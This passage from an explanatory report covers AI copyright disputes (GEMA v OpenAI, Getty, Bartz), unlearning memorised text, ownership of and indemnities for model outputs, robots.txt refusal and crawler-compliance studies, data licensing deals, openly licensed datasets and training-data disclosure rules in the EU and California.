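The claims also differed. GEMA alleged direct copying, and OpenAI ran its models on servers in several European locations, including one in Germany. Getty had to argue that rules about imported articles covered a model trained abroad. The type of model probably matters less, since image models can also retain training data, as Nicholas Carlini showed by extracting near-copies from them.

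The Munich judges held that it does not matter whether memorisation is described as storing text or as learning patterns, as long as the text can be recovered. Smith relied on that distinction when she called the weights purely the product of learned patterns and features, so some legal disagreement remains.

Both cases went to appeal. OpenAI filed its appeal in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and it was still pending when Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) appeared on 19 August. That article covers GEMA's second win, against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026. The court again found memorised works in a model, but because it was the same Munich court, the ruling adds little independent support.

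Getty received permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that it was taking the point to the Court of Appeal in 2026. Taylor Wessing (2026) says that even a win might cover only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion. The web version runs on servers abroad, so nobody imports its weights. A British business that downloads a model could then face a claim that a business using the same model online would not.

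### Deleting a work from a trained model

Retraining from scratch is a sure way to remove a book from a model, but it is expensive and works only if the developer also finds the book's text elsewhere in the training data. Cooper and colleagues found the same famous passages from *Beloved* in models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, probably because so many web pages quote them. Removing only the novel would leave those quotations in the dataset.

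Approximate unlearning takes much less computation. The developer trains the existing weights a little further so that the model stops producing the unwanted text. Two Microsoft researchers, Eldan and Russinovich, tried this in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023). They replaced names and phrases peculiar to the Harry Potter books with generic ones and trained a small Llama 2 model on the altered text. This took about one hour on a single graphics processor, while the original training took more than 184,000 processor-hours.

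The model largely stopped continuing the stories and did almost as well as before on general tests. But Lynch and colleagues, in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), found that it still retained knowledge of the books. In general, a developer can't prove that unlearning removed everything, even if its tests recover nothing.

A filter that blocks lyrics before they reach the user is even cheaper, but it would not fully satisfy the Munich court, which forbade OpenAI to reproduce the nine lyrics in its outputs and, separately, in its models. Each breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* says the judges acknowledged the difficulty of removing training data but still put the duty on the provider.

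They also made OpenAI disclose its use of the lyrics and the resulting revenue, and held the company liable for damages, but did not order it to destroy a model. Complete Music Update's *Songwriter AI victory in Europe as GEMA beats Suno in copyright lawsuit* reports that Suno must likewise stop using six songs, account for its revenue and pay damages. In London, Smith's ruling left Getty without a copyright remedy against the model. The *Bartz* settlement did not require Anthropic to destroy any models.

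A developer could nevertheless be forced to destroy a model. US copyright law allows judges to order the destruction of infringing copies, and Cooper and colleagues argue that this could extend to a model. In a 2021 privacy case, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Everalbum's models were far smaller than GPT-4, and a court would probably be more reluctant to order the destruction of a product with millions of users. Developers also replace their models often. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4 from its German chatbot more than six months before the Munich judgment, though it may well have trained GPT-4's successors on the same lyrics.

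### Whether an output infringes someone's work

Whether an output infringes an existing work is a separate question from whether anyone owns it. A chatbot answer that repeats a published poem infringes the poet's copyright even if the answer belongs to the user under the vendor's contract. An entirely original answer may infringe no copyright and still have no owner.

To decide infringement, courts compare the output with the earlier work. The user's good faith is generally no defence in US law, although it can reduce damages. The furniture retailer could therefore be liable if its customer-service tool reproduces two paragraphs from a published guide to restoring oak tables on its website, even if the retailer doesn't know the guide exists.

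The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in its outputs because the company controlled the models and the users' questions were simple. Responsibility could shift to a user who deliberately provokes a copy. Cooper and colleagues similarly suggest that the case against the developer is stronger when ordinary prompts produce the text than when someone runs thousands of prompts to obtain it. Neither approach clearly protects the retailer, which sits between the developer and the customer. The guide's publisher could plausibly sue both companies.

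### Who owns an output

In the United States, copyright requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this rule by trying to register a picture in an application that listed his "Creativity Machine" as the sole author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*), which left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

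Thaler had disclaimed any human contribution, so his case didn't establish how much copyright requires. The Copyright Office addressed this in January 2025, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. It concluded that prompts alone generally don't make the user an author, because they don't give enough control over how the system expresses an idea. A person can still have copyright in their own text that remains visible in the output, in creative changes they make to the output, or in an original selection and arrangement of outputs. The Office would decide each case on its facts.

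If the retailer publishes 5,000 unedited product descriptions from the model, a competitor can probably copy them without infringing the retailer's copyright. If an employee substantially rewrites 200 of them, the retailer can claim copyright in what the employee wrote. The retailer would be wise to keep the drafts, because it may have to show which words the employee wrote.

Vendors' terms cannot fill this gap. In their business terms as of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic assigned to the customer whatever rights they had in the outputs, "if any". The assignment stops the vendor from claiming the descriptions, but it can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise or transfer one that belongs to the publisher of the furniture guide. OpenAI also warned in its terms that other users might receive similar outputs, which the assignment did not cover.

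### What an indemnity leaves with the customer

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI began offering business customers broad copyright indemnities for generative AI in late 2023, and Anthropic soon followed. Under an indemnity, the vendor promises to pay the customer's legal costs and damages if a third party sues. Google's covers claims about both its training data and its models' output.

The promise has conditions. OpenAI's terms, as they stood in 2025, excluded claims where the customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, or had switched off or ignored filters and safety features. They also excluded outputs that the customer had modified or combined with other products, material the customer had no right to put in, and trademark claims over the use of outputs in trade. On terms like these, the retailer's position would look roughly like this:

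| What happens | Who probably bears the loss |
| --- | --- |
| The tool recites a guide from the vendor's training data | The vendor, if the retailer used the filters and had no reason to suspect copying |
| The tool repeats a manual that the retailer loaded without permission | The retailer |
| An employee asks for a close imitation of a rival's catalogue | The retailer |
| A generated advertisement uses another company's trademark | The retailer |
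| A court makes the vendor withdraw the model | The retailer, for lost sales and the cost of switching |
| A competitor copies the machine-written descriptions | The retailer, which may have no copyright to enforce |

The exclusion for modified and combined outputs is the most troublesome, because businesses rarely use a model's text unchanged. The retailer has connected the model to its own manuals, and its staff edit the answers. If the guide's publisher sues, the vendor could argue that the offending paragraphs came from the manuals or the editing. The retailer can search its own files for those paragraphs but would need the vendor to search the training data.

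An indemnity also protects customers only to the extent that the vendor can pay. A large vendor can easily cover one claim over a furniture guide, but if a court rules that a popular model infringes thousands of books, many customers could face claims at once, while the vendor faces damages of its own.

A business that downloads an open-weight model usually gets no indemnity. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.1 models, one of which reproduced *Harry Potter*, instead requires the user to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from the user's own use or distribution of the model.

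## Consent, licences and disclosure of training data

Most people whose writing trained a language model have never sued over its use. They posted reviews, answers and arguments on someone else's website, accepted its terms, probably without reading them, and heard nothing more. McGraw, Geer and Figueroa (2024) argue in *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off* that these people are becoming something like serfs.

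### Data feudalism

McGraw and colleagues compare data to land. Early developers found the internet an open wilderness and scraped as much of it as they could reach. Large companies stopped sharing their datasets freely after ChatGPT became popular, and platforms such as X and Reddit also restricted access. Early developers keep the data they collected, but later ones face these restrictions. McGraw and colleagues call this data feudalism, and see a "very real risk" that it will lock in the companies that moved first.

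They also treat privacy and copyright as two kinds of property right, with privacy protecting records of people's behaviour and copyright protecting what people write. Treating copyright as property is conventional, but treating privacy that way is doubtful. Someone who sells a house has no further say over it, whereas under the GDPR a person who consents to the use of their data can later withdraw that consent. If personal data were ordinary property, a platform could buy it outright through its terms of service, and its users might end up worse off.

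McGraw and colleagues describe users' consent as typically coerced, but "uninformed" seems more accurate. Nobody has to use Reddit, and courts often enforce take-it-or-leave-it terms. But a person who answered questions there in 2012 couldn't have considered a use that didn't exist yet, and closing the account now won't remove the answers from anyone's dataset.

### How a website owner refuses

A crawler is software that visits web pages and copies them. A compliant crawler first reads robots.txt, a file in which the site's owner names crawlers and lists the parts of the site each should avoid. With the lines "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /", the owner asks OpenAI's training crawler to stay off the whole site. The file can't block a crawler, so it works only if the crawler's operator chooses to follow it.

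Robots.txt is also a crude tool. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a richer protocol, points out that an owner can't use robots.txt to state a price or a licence, or to check that a crawler identifying itself as GPTBot really is GPTBot. The owner can refuse training but allow search only if the operator runs a separate crawler for each, as OpenAI does. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare introduced a partial fix, the line "ai-train=no", which applies to every crawler at once.

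A website's terms of service can refuse consent more precisely than its robots.txt, because they can forbid training and permit every other use. But most crawlers ignore the terms, and the terms often contradict the site's robots.txt.

The site's operator controls both methods but might not hold the copyright. If a pirate site hosts a novelist's book, the operator, not the novelist, controls the site's robots.txt file.

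### How many sites refuse

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three public training datasets, using archived copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service. Among the largest sources, the share of text from sites fully restricted by robots.txt rose from under 3% in April 2023 to between 20% and 33% in April 2024. A site counted as fully restricted if it fully barred at least one of several AI companies or web archives, so much of this text was still open to some developers. Terms of service restricted about 45% of C4, one of the three datasets. Sites refused OpenAI far more often than any other organisation.

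That was more than two years ago. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most-visited websites in September 2025 (*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, 2025). The newest measurement is from October 2026, when Lawenda crawled about 3.4 million sites in Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic (*Who sets the consent signal?*, 2026).

| Date | What was counted | Share refusing | Measured by |
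| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | Text from the largest sources in three datasets | 20% to 33% | Longpre and colleagues |
| April 2024 | All text in the same datasets | 5% to 7% | Longpre and colleagues |
| September 2025 | The thousand most-visited sites | 25.2% (GPTBot only) | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| September 2025 | The million most-visited sites | 10.6% (GPTBot only) | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
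| October 2026 | Sites in five European countries | 0.70% to 3.82%, by country | Lawenda |

Lawenda counted every small shop and club site he could reach, and popular sites refuse AI crawlers far more often than obscure ones, so the falling percentages don't mean that owners have become more willing to allow crawling. News sites refuse most often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 34.2% of news outlets blocked GPTBot, and in the sample for *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), about 75% of publishers had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point.

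Lawenda's figures are also probably too low. He took his list of sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and sites that block Common Crawl's crawler tend to be missing from it. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.30% of sites refused, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list.

More importantly, he found that 78% of the refusals in the Czech Republic came from default settings chosen by platforms or hosting companies, nearly all of them from one online-shop platform, Shoptet. Archived copies suggest that Shoptet introduced its default in August or September 2026. A Czech furniture shop may therefore have refused AI training without its owner knowing. When a platform or hosting company left owners to turn on the refusal themselves, at most 2.1% of its sites had it.

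McGraw and colleagues worry that platforms give away their users' data without real consent. Shoptet's default opt-out protects its users, but it doesn't record their choice either. EU law requires a valid opt-out to be the copyright owner's own decision, and it is unclear whether a default counts as one. The form of the opt-out also matters. According to Lawenda, an Amsterdam court found that a robots.txt file was insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers.

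### How far crawlers comply

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt on a busy university website. They posted four versions of the file for two weeks each. The last version banned most crawlers from the whole site, leaving robots.txt as the only file they could request and still comply. Under this ban, all requests from OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot complied, compared with only 20% from Perplexity's crawler and under 3% from ByteDance's Bytespider.

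GPTBot complied much less often when the file left one section of the site open, with only about 30% of its requests following the rules. The test also relied on crawlers using their real names. In August 2025, Cloudflare reported that Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had banned its declared crawler.

More of the dispute now concerns software that fetches a page to answer a user's question. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports that visits by training crawlers fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while retrieval visits rose by about 33%. OpenAI's fetcher had obeyed the total ban in the university test, but in December 2025 OpenAI dropped its promise that the fetcher would follow robots.txt. OpenAI now argues in its documentation that a person, not a crawler, starts each visit.

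The monitoring company TollBit found that about 15% of AI page fetchers reached forbidden pages on European sites in the first half of 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). OpenAI's fetcher did so on nearly half of the sites that had named it. TollBit sells licensing services to publishers, so it benefits if people believe robots.txt has failed, though OpenAI's own documentation supports the same conclusion.

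PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. A publisher that needs those readers may reluctantly leave its site open to crawlers, which fits McGraw and colleagues' idea of coerced consent better than Reddit's terms do.

Cloudflare can enforce a site owner's refusal by blocking the crawler in its network, which serves more than 20% of web domains. It announced that from 15 September 2026 it would block training crawlers and page fetchers by default on pages with advertisements, for domains new to its service.

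### Whether early collectors locked others out

McGraw told Farrow that only companies "who had access to the ocean before the ocean was divided up" would get to build language models. That prediction has not held up well. The Chinese company DeepSeek was founded in 2023, the year Reddit and X restricted access to their data. By December 2024 it had released a competitive model, V3, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Alibaba used about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models the following spring. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and only months behind the strongest American ones.

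Public data is harder to fence off than the comparison with land suggests, because copies made before a site blocks access can be copied again. Anyone can download FineWeb, a cleaned selection of Common Crawl with about 15 trillion tokens. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled its educational subset and found that over 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from sites that had since blocked Common Crawl from those same pages.

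They found no decline in the educational quality of FineWeb as a whole. The already small share of text from news outlets with a strong record for accuracy fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025.

The argument for data feudalism is stronger for data that never reached the open web. McGraw argued in the interview that Elon Musk bought Twitter for its data. Musk's AI company, xAI, acquired Twitter, by then renamed X, in March 2025, and X soon banned others from training large models on its posts. But exclusive data doesn't seem decisive, since Anthropic has one of the strongest models and owns neither a social network nor a search engine.

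OpenAI, however, has accused DeepSeek of training on ChatGPT's answers, and if that is right, DeepSeek partly relied on a company that had collected its data early. The newcomers were also rich (DeepSeek had a hedge fund behind it and Alibaba is one of China's largest companies), so a lack of money may have kept out more developers than a lack of data did. Refusals to allow data collection mainly disadvantage developers who respect them, since a developer that ignores them can still take most of what it wants.

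### What licensing deals pay for

A developer can also pay for access to data that its owner has restricted. In a typical licence, the owner provides a clean copy of its archive or access to a live feed, and permits training for a few years. Most prices are secret, but the parties or their representatives have disclosed the main terms of these three arrangements.

| Deal | What it covers | Length | Price | Who gets paid |
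| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit's data licences, January 2024 | Users' posts | Two to three years | $203 million in total | Reddit |
| Informa and Microsoft, May 2024 | Academic books and journals, non-exclusively | Payments to 2027 | Over $10 million at the start, then yearly payments | Informa, which owes authors royalties under their contracts |
| HarperCollins and an AI company, reportedly Microsoft, November 2024 | Selected older non-fiction, if the author agrees | Three years | $5,000 per book | Author and publisher, half each |

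Reddit disclosed the total value of its data licences in the prospectus for its stock market listing. It had about 73 million daily users at the time, so the licences were worth about $2.80 per daily user. The users were paid nothing, because they had already given Reddit a free licence to pass on their posts. Taylor & Francis, Informa's academic publisher, upset some of its authors by licensing their work. They said nobody had consulted them.

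HarperCollins asked its authors for permission to license their books for AI training. A three-year licence would cost $5,000 per book, of which the author would receive $2,500 unless a contract set a different split. The full price is higher than the roughly $3,100 per book that Anthropic paid in the *Bartz* settlement, though the comparison leaves out legal fees and the risk of a much larger award.

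Critics object that licensing favours rich incumbents. At HarperCollins's price, three years' use of the 482,000 books in *Bartz* would cost $2.4 billion, which Google could afford but a start-up could not. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti noticed a similar effect in robots.txt files, where licensing agreements led *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and others to allow OpenAI's crawlers and disallow its competitors' by name.

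Supporters reply that creators would get nothing without licensing, and that a non-exclusive licence leaves the owner free to sell to others. Both sides have a point, but the three deals suggest that licensing pays owners more reliably than it pays creators. Whoever holds rights in bulk can negotiate, while writers get only what an earlier contract gave them, which on Reddit was nothing. A law requiring licences would therefore probably strengthen the largest developers and publishers, unless it also guaranteed writers a share.

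### Training only on open text

Some researchers avoid needing either licences or fair use by collecting text that anyone may use. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) assembled 132 million documents, an estimated 1.35 trillion tokens. It accepts sources that never had copyright, sources whose copyright has ended or been given up by the owner, and sources whose licences allow training without awkward conditions.

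The third test excludes even Wikipedia, whose licence requires attribution and requires anyone who adapts the text to share the result on the same terms. Bommarito and colleagues think the licence could bind the finished model. Public access to a text therefore does not by itself give permission to train on it.

Company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission supply about 72% of the remaining tokens in KL3M, and court records, patents and regulations supply much of the rest. Including the filings depends on the licence test, which takes more judgement than checking whether a federal official wrote a document. Bommarito and colleagues have trained small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, on KL3M data and accept that the dataset may not cover every use on its own.

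The Common Pile, which the non-profit EleutherAI and its partners released in June 2025, is broader, with eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including Wikipedia. The team used it to train two seven-billion-parameter models, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. This was an achievement, since many people had assumed it was impossible, but Llama 2 was already two years old. Nobody has yet trained a leading model this way.

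Wrong licence labels are the hardest practical problem. In *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) give the example of a web page that links to a permissive licence. The licence may cover only one borrowed photograph, and software can't tell whether it covers the rest of the page. A dataset can also have an open licence as a collection even though the texts inside it do not. For this reason, many people wrongly believe that the popular dataset Dolma is openly licensed.

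Researchers at MIT and elsewhere audited more than 1,800 text datasets, most of them intended for further training of existing models. Over 70% left out some licence information and about half contained errors, according to MIT's *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* (2024). The correct licence was often stricter than the one listed. The furniture retailer might download such a dataset to improve its customer-service tool and trust the listed licence.

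Baack and colleagues report that outsiders can't get unrestricted bulk access to the public-domain books among the millions that Google scanned. This is probably the purest example of data feudalism, because access is restricted even though the works belong to everyone.

### What developers have to disclose

BIML's main remedy is regulation. McGraw told Duo that governments should make vendors provide "a list of exactly what crap it was that you ate". In his interview with Farrow, he compared such a list to the ingredients on a can of food, since it would let a buyer ask why a vendor had included Reddit or the notorious forum 4chan.

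Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop generative AI systems offered to Californians.

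| What an outsider might ask | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which websites did the developer scrape? | The top 10% of domains by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies | The sources or owners of its datasets, in summary |
| Is a particular book in the data? | Not covered | Not covered |
| Did it pay for any data? | Whether it has licences, with little detail | Whether it bought or licensed datasets |
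| How much data did it use? | A broad size band | A general range |
| When did it collect the data? | The latest date | The period of collection |

The EU's size bands are so broad that the middle one for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. Providers must name large public datasets, so a provider that used the pirated Books3 collection might have to disclose it. But according to Pinsent Masons, they need only describe private datasets from third parties "in a general manner" unless those datasets are already publicly known. A novelist could learn that a developer used Books3 and check whether her book is in it, but she would probably learn nothing from the summary if the developer used a private collection.

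Early compliance was poor. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively and found only five training-data summaries by 12 January 2026. The campaign group Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released major models without a meaningful summary. On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty, and it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

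The approach of that date seems to have prompted more providers to publish summaries. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had assessed 39 summaries by 7 August and estimates that 20 were missing. If that estimate is right, providers had published about two-thirds of the summaries due. The lab has also found summaries vague, incomplete and hard to locate. There is no single registry, according to Kieran Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, so a buyer has to search each provider's website.

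California's law is weaker still because it sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably have to rely on the state's general unfair competition law. xAI nevertheless sued to block the disclosure law in December 2025, arguing that it would force the company to give away trade secrets.

A developer could produce BIML's full list, although it would be long. Bommarito and colleagues record the source, licence and a digital fingerprint for every document in KL3M. Publishing this record carried little legal risk for them, whereas a company that scraped the web would be giving copyright owners a list of works to sue over. Baack and colleagues say that developers commonly cite the threat of litigation as a reason for disclosing less. A regulator that wants the whole list may therefore have to let auditors inspect it in confidence. That would help the retailer judge a vendor, but the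 novelist still wouldn't learn whether her book was on the list.
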